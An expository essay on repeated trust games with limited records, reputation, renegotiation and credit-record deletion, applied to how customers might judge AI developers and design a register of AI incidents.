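With a temptation of 0.5, one period of exclusion would be enough to deter betrayal, but the unravelling continues past that point. Once customers disregard failures that are three periods old, an agent that failed two periods ago can expect its failure not to count next period. It then has the same incentives as an agent with a clean record, so customers trust it too, and exclusion shrinks to one period. The same reasoning removes that last period. Failure then has no consequences for the agent, so it betrays customers however small the temptation.

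Neither a cleverer plan nor a longer record would solve this problem. The oldest period on today's record will have dropped off by tomorrow, so tomorrow's customer will not see it and it cannot affect how anyone treats the agent in future. The agent therefore has no reason to act differently today because of it. Today's customer then has no reason to consider it either, so the record is in effect one period shorter. The same argument applies to the next-oldest period, and so on until no period matters, whether the record covers three weeks or ten years. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019) conclude in the published version of *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* that exact records of limited length cannot sustain trust in any equilibrium that survives small disturbances to the payoffs.

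Bhaskar and Thomas show that, in this setting, keeping a public record of which customers have dealt with excluded agents would not deter customers from doing so. The record could deter them only if agents treated the customers on it worse. But an agent's future depends only on its own record, and no later customer will see whom it dealt with, so it has no reason to be less honest with a customer who once dealt with an excluded agent.

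The credit market offers a partial check. Studies that Bhaskar and Thomas cite found that people's credit scores and access to credit rise sharply when a bankruptcy is removed from their records. If lenders reasoned like the customers above, they would start lending earlier, as the removal date approached. The studies compared borrowers before and after removal and did not test for earlier lending. Still, the sharp rise suggests that many lenders hold back until removal, so in practice exclusion does not unravel completely. One likely reason is that borrowers differ in risk, and a past bankruptcy is evidence of how risky they are.

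### The general theorem

Bhaskar and Thomas adapted their proof from an earlier, much more general one. In *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) consider games in which players move one at a time and at most one of them has an unlimited view of the past. They prove that in every "purifiable" equilibrium, the players ignore any past event that does not directly affect present or future payoffs. Economists call such strategies Markov strategies. In the trust game, last week's betrayal does not affect the payoffs from this week's choices, so players who ignore such events play each week as if it were the only one, and no trust develops.

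Purifiability is a test of robustness that goes back to the game theorist John Harsanyi. Any table of payoffs is an approximation. In practice, the customer's need for the work and the developer's cost of doing a careful job vary slightly from week to week, and each side knows its own variations but not the other's. An equilibrium is purifiable if the players could behave in nearly the same way in a game that includes such variations, and if the match becomes exact as the variations shrink to zero. Bhaskar and colleagues use a lenient version of the test, in which an equilibrium passes if this holds for at least one pattern of variations.

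The test matters because an equilibrium with trust exists when the record covers just one period. In the running example, the customer always trusts the agent after a success, and trusts it with a probability of about 22% after a failure or a period without trust. The agent betrays one time in five, whatever its record.

Neither side gains by deviating from this. The agent's q is always 0.8, so the customer expects 0 whether it trusts or refuses, and may as well choose at random. At 22%, the loss of trust after a failure is just large enough to cancel the temptation of 2, so the agent is indifferent too. The agent gets about 0.89 per period and the customer gets 0. No equilibrium of this game gives the agent more, even with a full record.

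But the customer expects the same conduct after a failure as after a success, so its only reason to treat the two records differently is that the equilibrium requires it. If its need for the work varies slightly from week to week, it will strictly prefer to trust when the need is a little higher than usual and to refuse when it is a little lower, whatever the record shows. Once the customer stops responding to the record, the agent has no reason ever to honour trust, and the equilibrium no longer holds.

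Bhaskar and colleagues show the same thing with an established chain of shops that faces a new potential competitor each period. Each competitor knows only what happened in the period before. Suppose competitors entered only after seeing the chain give way. A patient chain would then fight every entrant to keep later competitors out, so its record would no longer predict its behaviour. Even a competitor who had just seen the chain give way would expect a fight and stay out, which means the competitors' plan cannot be part of an equilibrium. There is an equilibrium in which the chain fights half the time, but small payoff variations destroy it, just as they destroy the random equilibrium in the trust game.

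### What the result assumes

The assumption about memory can still hold when anyone can look up an old scandal in seconds, because it depends on how far back principals actually look. A customer who reads only the last year of reviews has a one-year memory. Word of mouth does not reliably extend that memory. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that someone selling a firm, for example, would rather pass on whichever version of its history raises the price.

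A very short record can be enough to sustain punishment if it summarizes the past. In an example from Bhaskar and colleagues, a single public marker, updated each period from its own previous value, replaces the entire history, and punishment survives small variations in payoffs. In the trust game, a list would work the same way if it showed whether an agent is in good standing and, if not, how many periods of exclusion remain. Customers would not need to know what the agent did or when. But someone has to keep the list accurately, and must not extend an exclusion because of a failure that occurs during it. Governments publish exclusion lists with end dates, but these match the design only in part, because a contractor that offends again can be debarred again.

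A record that hides the dates of failures can also prevent the collapse, because customers cannot tell which agents' exclusion is nearly over. Keeping records for longer does not always help. *Memory and Markets*, by Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, studies sellers whose quality changes over time. When average quality is low, unlimited records always cause the market to break down, while deleting records at the right time can keep it going.

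The robustness test is reasonable, but it assumes that small variations in payoffs are independent from one period to the next. If a developer's cost of careful work is high this month and tends to stay high, a betrayal this month is evidence about the next one, so the customer has a reason of its own to respond to the record. When agents differ in lasting, hidden ways like this, a short memory may do no harm. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) finds that the worst outcomes for buyers in an older reputation model depend on buyers reacting to the distant past or to fine details of the history. The impossibility result is therefore best read as showing that limited, exact records cannot create good incentives without lasting differences between agents, which real agents always have.

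The order of moves also matters. In the trust game, the agent knows that the principal has trusted it before it decides how to behave. Suppose instead that it must decide first, or without knowing whether it has been trusted, as a developer does when it chooses how carefully to test a model before learning who will rely on it. Customers then need only a one-period record, and they trust the agent only if last period's customer trusted it and it succeeded. After a failure, the agent expects no trust and cuts corners, so any customer who trusted it by mistake would lose 4. If the agent could see that it had been trusted, it would instead be careful in order to restore its reputation, and customers would trust it for that reason. Bhaskar and colleagues construct an equilibrium of this kind for their chain of shops. In the trust game, however, a failure would exclude the agent permanently, so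 an accident would eventually end trust in even an honest agent.

### A single principal with a long future

The customers in these models are short-run players, meaning they care only about the current period. In any equilibrium, they must do what is best for them in that period, given what they expect the long-run player to do (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990, *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*). A government or large company that expects to deal with the same developer for years is not limited to what is best for it in the current period.

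In the running example, the principal would have good reason to enforce the full exclusion after a failure. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can expect a total of 8.9 when the agent is in good standing and 6.5 at the start of a three-period exclusion. Suppose the agent would take early forgiveness as proof that the principal never carries out its threats, and would betray it from then on. By forgiving early, the principal would lose 4 at once and gain nothing afterwards, so it is better off waiting.

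Such a principal still needs a long memory. Bhaskar and colleagues note that their argument also applies to long-lived players whose strategies look back only a fixed number of periods. Suppose a company refuses any supplier that has failed in the last three months. In the third month after a failure, the company will notice that the supplier now has every reason to behave. If it therefore buys from the supplier early, the policy unravels just as it did with a crowd of customers. Large organisations also change their managers, and a new manager may know little beyond the last few reports.

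The other difficulty is that the two sides can renegotiate. At the start of the exclusion, each expects 6.5, but each would expect 8.9 if they agreed to forget the failure. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players would carry out a punishment that hurts them both when a better arrangement is plainly available. The threat was supposed to work because the two sides can cooperate, and they still can after one act of cheating.

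Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no situation that can arise in it is worse for both players than another. The three-period exclusion fails this condition because both players do worse during it than they normally do. Farrell and Maskin also give a test for what two patient players can achieve under this restriction. To punish the agent, the players need a way of behaving that gives the principal at least its normal payoff and gives the agent less than its normal payoff, even if the agent cheats during the punishment.

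When the test is applied to the trust game without accidents, the principal can get at most about 0.41 per period instead of 1. Refusing trust gives the principal 0, which is less than its normal payoff, while trusting the agent fully lets the agent take 3 by betraying. The best punishment is partial trust, where the principal trusts the agent only a fraction t of the time and the agent makes amends by behaving perfectly. The principal then gets t per period, and the agent could get up to 3t by cheating. This works as a punishment only if the agent's normal payoff is at least three times the principal's. Given the game's payoffs, that condition produces the 0.41 limit, at which the agent betrays about 12% of the time and gets 1.24.

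Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a mistake in one step of Farrell and Maskin's proof that certain conditions guarantee a pair of payoffs is achievable. They repaired it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The limit of 0.41 comes from the other half of the theorem, so it still holds.

Renegotiation does much less damage in the prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. A player who cheats must cooperate for a while as the other defects, and the other player profits from this, so has no reason to end the punishment early. Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989) extends that result to other games. A principal in the trust game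 cannot punish this way, because it can harm the agent only by refusing an exchange that benefits them both.

Evans and Maskin (1989) proved that in almost every two-player game, patient players have a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for both. But an efficient equilibrium can still be bad for the principal. The arrangement in which the principal gets 0.41 is efficient, because any improvement for the principal would come at the agent's expense.

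Theorists disagree about how much weight to give these limits. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* points out that the early definitions lead to contrasting conclusions and leave open what happens when one player proposes to forgive and forget and the other refuses. A principal known for refusing such proposals might keep its threat credible. Fines would remove the difficulty. According to *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013), if the offender can pay the victim and both return to normal at once, the punishment wastes nothing and neither side can gain by agreeing to skip it. A principal that could not collect a fine after the misconduct would need to hold a deposit in advance.

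Having many principals can help too. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, study communities in which someone who cheats one partner faces punishment from many. They find that being able to renegotiate does not weaken enforcement if everyone can see what everyone else does. The self-enforcing exclusion with a full record similarly resists renegotiation. An excluded agent can promise a one-time customer that it will behave, but the customer has no reason to believe it, because the agent's future depends on later customers, who will readmit it on the same date whether or not it keeps the promise. A single long-term principal could agree with the agent to wipe the record clean, and would then have some reason to expect good behaviour, until the agent learned that the principal would always agree.

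## Choosing what record of past conduct to keep and show

Exact records of limited length cannot sustain trust when agents differ only in their pasts, because principals can pick out the agents whose most recent failure is about to drop off the record. Bhaskar and Thomas propose hiding the dates of failures. The record keeper still looks back K periods but shows principals only a label, which is "good" if the agent has had no failure in that time and "bad" otherwise.

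### How two labels keep offenders out

Suppose K is 3, and principals trust agents with a good label and refuse the rest. As before, three periods of exclusion are enough to deter agents with a good label from betrayal.

Principals also need a reason to refuse agents with a bad label. If a principal trusts such an agent and it betrays, the agent gains 2 and its three periods of exclusion start again. The agent's loss depends on how much of the exclusion it has already served, which the agent knows and the principal does not.

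| Agent's last failure | Loss from starting the exclusion again | What it does if someone trusts it |
|---|---|---|
| Three periods ago | 2.07 | Honours trust |
| Two periods ago | 1.30 | Betrays |
| Last period | 0.62 | Betrays |

As with exact records, an agent about to be cleared has as much to lose as one with a good label. Agents further from being cleared must wait longer however they behave, and getting 2 today is worth more to them than keeping their progress toward being cleared.

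Accidents happen at a steady rate and excluded agents only wait, so in the long run each of the three stages contains a third of the agents with bad labels. A principal that sees a bad label therefore estimates q to be one third, far below the threshold of 0.8. It would lose 2.33 on average by trusting the agent, so it refuses even though it has not committed to doing so. When the record is new, the stages are not equally common, but q still never rises above about 0.35.

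The record must cover at least two periods. If it covered only one, every agent with a bad label would be about to lose it and would therefore behave well, so principals would trust all of them.

### The cost to agents that did nothing wrong

Only agents that had accidents are excluded. In the running example, they make up 13% of all agents at any time, or (3 × 0.05) / (1 + 3 × 0.05), the same share as with a complete history and an exclusion of the same length.

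If investigators could identify half of the accidents and remove them from the record, only 7% of agents would have a bad label, and three periods of exclusion would still be enough to deter betrayal.

The burden falls most heavily on accident-prone agents. With a four-period record, an agent that fails 10% of the time has a bad label in 29% of periods, compared with 17% for one that fails 5% of the time. Bhaskar and Thomas point out that this strengthens the deterrent, because accident-prone agents are worth less to principals even when they mean well, and they make up a larger share of agents with bad labels than of all agents.

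### When principals have little to lose

The two labels can fail when betrayal does little harm. If only one in K agents with a bad label would behave, principals refuse them all only if L is greater than 1/(K − 1), which is 0.5 for a three-period record. The running example's L of 4 is well above that. But if L were 0.4, the trust threshold would be 0.29, so principals would gain by trusting agents with bad labels, and nothing would deter betrayal.

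A four-period record would solve the problem in that case, because only one in four agents with a bad label would behave. But lengthening the record does not always help. Agents have more to lose by restarting a longer exclusion, so they begin behaving well earlier. With a five-period record, two in five agents with a bad label would behave, which is worse than with three periods. If L were 0.3, the shortest record that worked would cover 48 periods, and 71% of agents would have a bad label at any time.

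Bhaskar and Thomas show that principals can keep the short record if they occasionally trust agents with bad labels. Recent offenders betray that trust and restart their exclusion, while agents about to be cleared mostly honor it and lose their bad labels. Recent offenders then make up more of the bad group, so q, the chance that an agent in that group honors trust, falls until principals are indifferent between trusting and refusing.

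In their numerical example, unlike the running one, honest agents fail 10% of the time and L is only 0.315. If principals refused every agent with a bad label, the record would have to cover 30 periods, and only a quarter of agents would have a good label. If the record instead covers four periods and principals trust an agent with a bad label 2.8% of the time, 70.5% of agents have a good label. This raises principals' average payoff per period from 0.25 to 0.705, and the expected payoff of an agent with a good label from 0.537 to 0.775.

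This arrangement serves the principals badly at still lower values of L, because the less betrayal hurts them, the harder it is to stop them from trusting offenders. When L is 0.1, agents with good labels honour trust only 38% of the time, and principals average 0.084.

Another solution is to make agents apply for trust, at a small cost. In the running example, being trusted early is worth 0.89 to an agent about to be cleared and 2.35 to one that failed last period, so the second agent is more eager to apply if there is any chance of success. Principals can therefore reasonably treat an application from an agent with a bad label as a sign that it intends to betray them, and refuse it however small L is. Agents with bad labels then don't apply, because they would bear the cost and still be refused.

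Bhaskar and Thomas also construct a record that gives a bad label to most agents with one recent failure and a good label to agents with two. An agent with a bad label would then betray anyone who trusted it, because a second failure would change its label to good. They concede that this is unrealistic. An agent with one failure would also have good reason to bribe a principal to let it fail again.

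### Short records when some agents are always honest

All agents in this model would betray if they gained from it. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* instead studies a seller who might be of a type that always behaves well. Buyers see how often the seller behaved well in the last K periods, but not in which order. The seller chooses its conduct without seeing whether the buyer trusts it, and it gains less from cheating a buyer who trusts it than from cheating one who doesn't.

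A patient seller can then secure nearly the full value of a good reputation in every equilibrium, even if buyers see only one past period. But buyers can count on good treatment only if the record is short enough. With a long record of K periods, the seller can cheat once every K periods. Each buyer sees one lapse and knows that the seller is not the honest type, but the chance that it will cheat this time is only one in K. A longer record therefore lets more buyers see each lapse but gives each of them less reason to act on it. If buyers trust the seller whenever the chance of good treatment exceeds 0.8, they will overlook the lapse once the record covers more than five periods.

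Buyers can also be cheated when they see the exact dates of a seller's recent lapses, a case Liu and Skrzypacz analyse in *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles* (2014). A buyer who sees a lapse knows that the seller is an opportunist, but also that the seller is rebuilding its record and has a reason to behave for now. Buyers therefore trust the seller a little more each period. Eventually the lapse drops off the visible record, and the seller cheats new buyers who cannot tell it from an honest one. The earlier buyers, who knew the seller was an opportunist, profit from this "reputation bubble" at the later buyers' expense.

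Bhaskar and Thomas summarise a result by Ekmekci about buyers who are unsure of a seller's type and see its conduct imperfectly. The seller's reputation eventually fades if records are unlimited, but it can persist if ratings are suitably limited.

### Getting failures onto the record

A record is of little use if it leaves out failures. Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, studies a seller that can erase the record of its conduct after each sale, which costs it less than behaving well. Online sellers do something similar when they pay buyers to delete bad reviews or threaten to sue them. In the model, honest sellers never erase anything, and buyers see the remaining entries but not how many are missing or how long the seller has been in business.

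If sellers can erase parts of their records, a short clean record could belong to a new honest seller or to an old opportunist that has erased the rest, so buyers are wary of short records. An opportunist can always cheat, erase the evidence and keep its present standing, so it will behave well only if its standing improves quickly with each good entry. If sellers stay in business long enough, buyers need to see a longer record than an opportunist is willing to build. The opportunist then gains almost nothing from its reputation, even when nearly all sellers are honest.

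A promise never to erase anything helps little if buyers doubt it even slightly. Pei cites a finding that 99.3% of reviews on eBay are positive, although far more than 0.7% of buyers are dissatisfied. In his model, showing how long each seller has been in business would expose missing entries, because every period should have left one.

Victims may also have their own reasons to keep quiet. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) considers three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, who work together in pairs. Each pair meets at random times, and both partners choose how much effort to make. Greater effort benefits the other partner more but is also more tempting to withhold. People can hide past meetings from the third person but cannot invent them.

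With numbers chosen for convenience, each pair can sustain an effort of 1 if Bob and Carol each ignore how Ann treats the other. If everyone automatically heard about cheating and permanently shunned anyone who cheated, all three could sustain an effort of 2.

Suppose Ann cheats Bob, and he can choose whether to tell Carol. If he tells her, they will both shun Ann, and he and Carol will continue at an effort of 1, which is worth 2 to him in total. If he says nothing, Carol will make an effort of 2, and he can get 6 by cheating her. He has already lost Ann as a partner, so he need not worry about how she would react. Ali and Miller prove that, for this reason, permanent ostracism works no better than leaving each pair to itself.

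Forgiveness makes Bob more willing to report. If Ann will eventually return, he can expect to cooperate with her again, and becoming an offender himself would delay that. Ali and Miller prove that temporary ostracism can sustain more cooperation than permanent ostracism if the members are patient enough or the group is large enough. In their proof, each offender returns at a separate random time, and the same design would bring no improvement if all offenders returned together.

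Permanent ostracism can work if meetings are public and the participants can prove what happened. Carol then knows that Bob has something to report, so she holds his silence against him. If Ann and Bob can prove only that they met, both have a reason to tell Carol that the meeting went well.

This motive for silence does not apply to an ordinary customer in the trust game, who has no Carol to cheat. It could apply to a company that builds a product on an AI developer's model, because that company has its own customers who trust it. If the company has lost a valuable relationship with the developer, it may have less to lose by cheating its customers.

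### Evidence from deleted credit records

Consumer credit provides field evidence on what happens when a record disappears. *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market* (Musto, 2004) studied Americans whose bankruptcies were removed from their credit reports after ten years, the legal limit. Their credit scores, number of bank cards and combined credit limit then rose substantially. Scores rose most for the more creditworthy people. Later, the group as a whole had lower scores and missed more payments than their scores before the deletion had predicted.

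*Bad Credit, No Problem* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2016) compared people whose bankruptcy flags were removed at different times. Removal led to a large increase in credit limits and a considerable increase in borrowing. According to Bhaskar and Thomas, the improvement in credit scores corresponded to a fall of 3 percentage points in the predicted risk of default, from 32%. The predicted risk fell when the flag was removed, so a sudden improvement in the borrowers' conduct is unlikely to explain it.

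The deleted flags still predicted trouble with credit, but they did not predict how people would do at work, and deletion had no effect on employment or earnings. In Sweden, by contrast, Bos and Liberman found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Credit Market Information* that people were more likely to have a job and earned more when records of their defaults disappeared sooner. A record can therefore harm a person well outside the market where they defaulted. Bos and Liberman note that these effects may encourage repayment, but may also make a difficult period worse for vulnerable households.

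Deleting many people's records at once also affects people who never defaulted. In 2012, Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. They made up about 67% of all borrowers in default and owed relatively small amounts, according to Zimmerman in *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*.

Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, used machine learning to estimate how the deletion of default records changed lenders' predictions of default. People whose predicted risk fell borrowed 11.8% more, while those whose predicted risk rose borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Predicted risk rose most for poorer people with short borrowing histories who had not defaulted, because lenders could no longer tell them apart from similar people who had. In the researchers' model, the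 overall gains from lending fell under various assumptions about how lenders set prices.

A smaller deletion in the United States had a similar effect. In 2017, credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from consumer reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that, after a year, people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6%. Among people without such records, credit shifted away from groups in which the records had been common.

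These results show that old defaults contain information about borrowers and that lenders use it. They do not measure how many people repay their debts to avoid a bad record, which is the effect that matters in the model with two labels. That effect is plausible, because Fay, Hurst and White found that the financial benefits of default explain household bankruptcies better than misfortune does, as summarised in *The Design of Credit Information Systems* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2017). Bhaskar and Thomas also suggest that the purpose of credit scores, predicting default, may conflict with giving borrowers good incentives.

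### Designing a register of AI incidents

A register of AI incidents could keep every detail for engineers and investigators while showing customers much less. But copying the two labels would be difficult because incidents tend to become public with their dates, as Lemkin's did. A developer that publishes its own incident reports, as OpenAI does, may well date them too.

Even a register without dates can reveal them, because anyone who saves a copy each week can see when a label changed. An agent about to be cleared would also gain from revealing when it last failed, because a principal would trust the agent immediately if it believed the claim.

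The labels can work without perfect secrecy. In the running example, a three-period record still deters betrayal if up to about 12% of principals know the dates and trust the agents about to be cleared. A four-period record works if up to about 75% do, but it gives 17% of agents a bad label instead of 13%. A designer who expects leaks should therefore make the exclusion somewhat longer than the minimum.

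This approach suits a marketplace with many sellers of AI agents, where the operator controls what buyers see. It is much less suited to the few developers of the most advanced models, because customers read about their failures in the news.

AI systems and developers also differ in lasting ways, so a bare label would leave out useful evidence, especially about whether a failure was an accident or a betrayal. A register could describe what happened and why without giving the date, and could omit proven accidents from the label. After a proven betrayal, hiding the date matters less if the betrayal reveals a lasting trait, because principals then have reason to refuse the agent no matter how long ago it happened.

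The register should list each system's failures, along with where and for how long it has been used. Otherwise, an entry with no failures could mean that the system is reliable, that hardly anyone uses it, or that someone has kept its failures out. Others besides developers should be able to file reports, and developers should not be able to remove them. Ali and Miller's result gives some reason to limit how long a report has consequences, mainly where those reporting are companies with customers of their own.

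An end date would also hurt some developers, if the Chilean results are any guide. Once old incidents disappear, customers can no longer distinguish a developer that had several from one that had none. New developers with clean but short records are the most likely to lose business, because they have little besides that record to show customers.

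## When a reputation gives the agent reason to behave

When agents differ only in their pasts, deterrence must come from how the record is kept and read. But if some agents would behave well without any incentive, a failure is itself a reason to refuse an agent, because it suggests the agent isn't one of them. An opportunist that wants principals to keep trusting it must therefore avoid failures that would expose it.

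The opportunist in the Bayesian example betrayed at a fixed rate. If it can instead choose whether to betray, its choice depends on what principals would infer from good behaviour.

### A small doubt before a known last period

When both sides know that a contract ends in week 12, backward induction rules out trust from the start. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt about one side's motives can reverse this. Their monopolist resembles the chain of shops in Bhaskar and colleagues' example, but it knows which market is the last. Fighting a competitor costs more than giving way, so by backward induction it should always give way. But if competitors think there is a small chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting, even one that doesn't would fight early on so that they keep suspecting it does. Competitors foresee this and stay out until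 near the end.

The trust game works in much the same way. Suppose the customer assigns probability p to the developer being honest, meaning it always honours trust. Otherwise, the developer is an opportunist with the usual temptation of 2. Assume for now that there are no involuntary failures, so one bad outcome exposes an opportunist.

In week 12 an opportunist betrays, so the customer trusts only if p, the customer's probability that the developer is honest, is at least 0.8. If p is below 0.8 in week 11, then in equilibrium an opportunist honours trust that week just often enough for good conduct to raise p to 0.8. If opportunists always honoured trust in week 11, good conduct would leave p unchanged and the customer would refuse in week 12, so opportunists would gain nothing by behaving. If they never honoured it, good conduct would prove a developer honest, so an opportunist would gain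 by behaving in week 11 and cheating in week 12.

By Bayes' rule, good conduct raises the belief from p to p/q, where q is the overall probability of good conduct. For the new belief to be 0.8, q must be p/0.8. The customer trusts in week 11 if q is at least 0.8, which requires p to be at least 0.64. The required p is multiplied by 0.8 for each earlier week, so with n weeks left the customer trusts when p is above 0.8ⁿ.

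A twelve-week contract that starts with a belief of 0.3 goes as follows, as long as the customer keeps trusting the developer and the developer has not yet betrayed that trust.

| Week | Belief that the developer is honest | Chance that an opportunist honours trust | q | Customer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.30 | 100% | 1.00 | Trusts |
| 7 | 0.30 | 88% | 0.92 | Trusts |
| 8 | 0.33 | 70% | 0.80 | Trusts with probability 74% |
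| 9 | 0.41 | 66% | 0.80 | Trusts with probability 74% |
| 10 | 0.51 | 59% | 0.80 | Trusts with probability 74% |
| 11 | 0.64 | 44% | 0.80 | Trusts with probability 74% |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0% | 0.80 | Trusts with probability 74% |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the 74% makes an opportunist indifferent between betraying now and waiting a week. If the customer refuses once, the belief stays the same but the requirement rises, so trust does not resume.

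After six perfect weeks the belief is still 0.3, because both types behave well in those weeks and the good record is therefore no evidence of honesty. The customer was still right to trust. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) saw a similar danger in online markets, where a seller could build a reputation quickly "with the intent of cashing it out".

If the contract is long, even a tiny initial chance that the agent is honest can be enough for trust. A one-in-a-thousand chance is enough at the start of any contract of 31 weeks or more. In Kreps and Wilson's own example, where the threshold is one half, the same chance is enough with about ten rounds. Milgrom pointed out to them that a similar result can hold even if every competitor knows that the monopolist is ordinary, as long as they are unsure whether the others know it too.

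A monopolist with a weak reputation can improve it by fighting the competitors who challenge it, but a developer with a weak reputation gets no chance to improve it because customers turn the developer away. If p is initially below 0.07, the twelve-week contract never starts.

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested the theory in the laboratory. A borrower dealt with eight lenders in turn, and each lender knew what had happened before. Lenders got 10 for refusing a loan, 40 if the borrower repaid and −100 if the borrower defaulted. Lending therefore had the higher expected payoff when the chance of repayment was above 79%, almost the same threshold as in the running example. An ordinary borrower got 60 by repaying and 150 by defaulting. In some sessions, a third of borrowers had payoffs that made repayment the better choice, and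 lenders could not tell which kind of borrower they faced.

With those numbers, lenders should always lend in the first four rounds, and ordinary borrowers should always repay in the first three. In later rounds, lenders should lend to borrowers with clean records about 64% of the time. Experienced subjects came fairly close to this pattern, lending often early on and defaulting more towards the end, but ordinary borrowers repaid more often than the theory predicted. The results made more sense if lenders assumed a 17% chance that a borrower with every reason to default would repay anyway. Camerer and Weigelt called this assumption a "homemade prior", a doubt about borrowers' motives that people seem to bring with them to the experiment.

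### How long a patient agent has to wait

Kreps and Wilson's conclusion depends on which unusual type the principals have in mind. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that a suitably chosen unusual type can support a wide range of outcomes, as Wolitzky recounts in *Lecture 9* (2024). Levine and Fudenberg's result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989) is much less sensitive to this choice.

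In their model, a patient agent meets a sequence of principals, who each play once and see all previous play. Both sides move at the same time, so the agent decides how carefully to work without knowing whether the current principal trusts it. Principals think there is some chance, however small, that the agent is a type that always behaves well, and they may think other unusual types are possible too. In every equilibrium, a sufficiently patient agent then earns on average almost as much as if it could publicly commit to good behaviour.

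The proof limits how often principals could refuse an agent that behaved well every time, without working out what the agent does in equilibrium. Suppose principals start with a belief of 0.1 that the agent is the honest type. A principal refuses only when it puts the chance of good behaviour below 0.8. If the agent then behaves well, Bayes' rule divides the belief by that chance, so the belief grows by more than a quarter. The belief never falls in other periods. Ten increases of a quarter take it from 0.1 to 0.93, and an eleventh would take it above 1, which is impossible. Principals can therefore refuse the agent at most ten times, however long the game lasts.

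The general limit on refusals is the logarithm of the initial belief divided by the logarithm of the threshold. The agent could always behave well, so its equilibrium payoff must be at least what it would get by doing so. If it gets 0 when refused, that payoff is lowest when all the refusals come first.

| Initial belief that the agent is honest | Most refusals possible | Guaranteed average payoff, discount factor 0.9 | Guaranteed average payoff, discount factor 0.99 |
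|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 0.04 | 0.74 |

The agent in the running example, with a discount factor of 0.9, is too impatient for the guarantee to be worth much. The argument also shows only that principals come to expect good behaviour, which is enough for them to trust the agent, and not that they come to believe it is honest by nature.

In the trust game, even this guarantee disappears, because a refusal leaves the belief about the agent unchanged and refusals can continue indefinitely. Pei notes that the standard theorems then guarantee a patient agent nothing above 0. An honest developer without customers can stay that way because nobody sees how it would treat them. It can try to avoid this by making its conduct visible before anyone relies on it, for example by letting outsiders watch how it tests its models. That brings its situation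 closer to the game with simultaneous moves.

A principal with a long future has a further reason to hesitate, because an agent that behaves well while the principal holds back may not do so once the principal trusts it. In Wolitzky's example, an agent might behave well until the principal finally responds as the agent hoped, then turn on the principal permanently. The theorem fails for a long-term principal because, unlike a one-time principal, it has to worry about how its trust will affect the agent's later behaviour. Some random noise in what the principal observes can restore the theorem, because the principal then sees how the agent behaves in a wider range of situations.

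The agent also needs enough time to benefit from its reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies when a long-run player can still earn the full value of a reputation if the game may end early. An agent that might face ten refusals gets little from the guarantee if the relationship will probably end after five.

Principals must also have a realistic idea of what honest conduct looks like. In *The fragility of reputation effects*, Vong (2026) considers customers who expect a committed firm to produce good results slightly more often than any firm can. Suppose honest work succeeds 95% of the time, but customers think a developer committed to honesty would succeed 96% of the time. A long record of 95% success then looks more like that of an opportunist that has been behaving well. Vong proves that such a mistake, however small, can eliminate everything a patient agent would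 gain from reputation.

The damage is slow when the mistake is small. With these numbers, the odds that the developer is honest rather than an opportunist that always behaves halve about every 570 periods. Vong's theorem holds the size of the mistake constant while agents become ever more patient, so 570 periods become negligible to them. The result matters less for a contract of a year or two. The direction of the mistake also matters. If customers expected only 94% from an honest developer, the developer could match that, and the reputation effect would survive.

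### When every type is tempted

Pei drops the convenient assumption that some agents always behave well, whatever the temptation. Every type of seller in his model is tempted, though some less than others. Buyers see all past outcomes, and sellers never fail involuntarily.

An agent's Stackelberg payoff is the most it could get by publicly committing to a pattern of behaviour before principals decide whether to trust it. In the running example, always honouring trust gives the agent 1. But principals are willing to trust at any q of 0.8 or more, so an agent that could commit itself would promise to honour trust 80% of the time and betray it the other 20%. It would get 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.4, and the principals would get nothing on average.

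Without commitment, an agent whose type everyone knows can get an equilibrium payoff of at most 1 per period. Principals trust it only if they expect it to honour trust with positive probability, so whenever they trust it, honouring trust must be among its best choices. The agent would therefore do equally well by always honouring trust, which gives it at most 1 per period.

Some agents do better when principals are uncertain about their type. Suppose the agent might instead be a less tempted type, with g equal to 0.5. That type has nobody better to imitate, so it still gets at most 1. If principals trusted it every period while it betrayed them a fifth of the time, it would get its Stackelberg payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.5, or 1.1. Because it can get at most 1, principals can trust it only about 91% of the time (1/1.1) when it behaves that way. The more tempted type can imitate it and get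 91% of 1.4, or about 1.27.

Pei proves that this is the best a patient agent can do, and that some equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to it. If g is the agent's own temptation and g₁ the lowest temptation that principals consider possible, the formula in the running example becomes

best payoff = (1 + 0.2g) / (1 + 0.2g₁).

| Lowest temptation that principals consider possible | Best payoff for an agent with a temptation of 2 |
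|---|---|
| 2 (its own) | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 1.37 |
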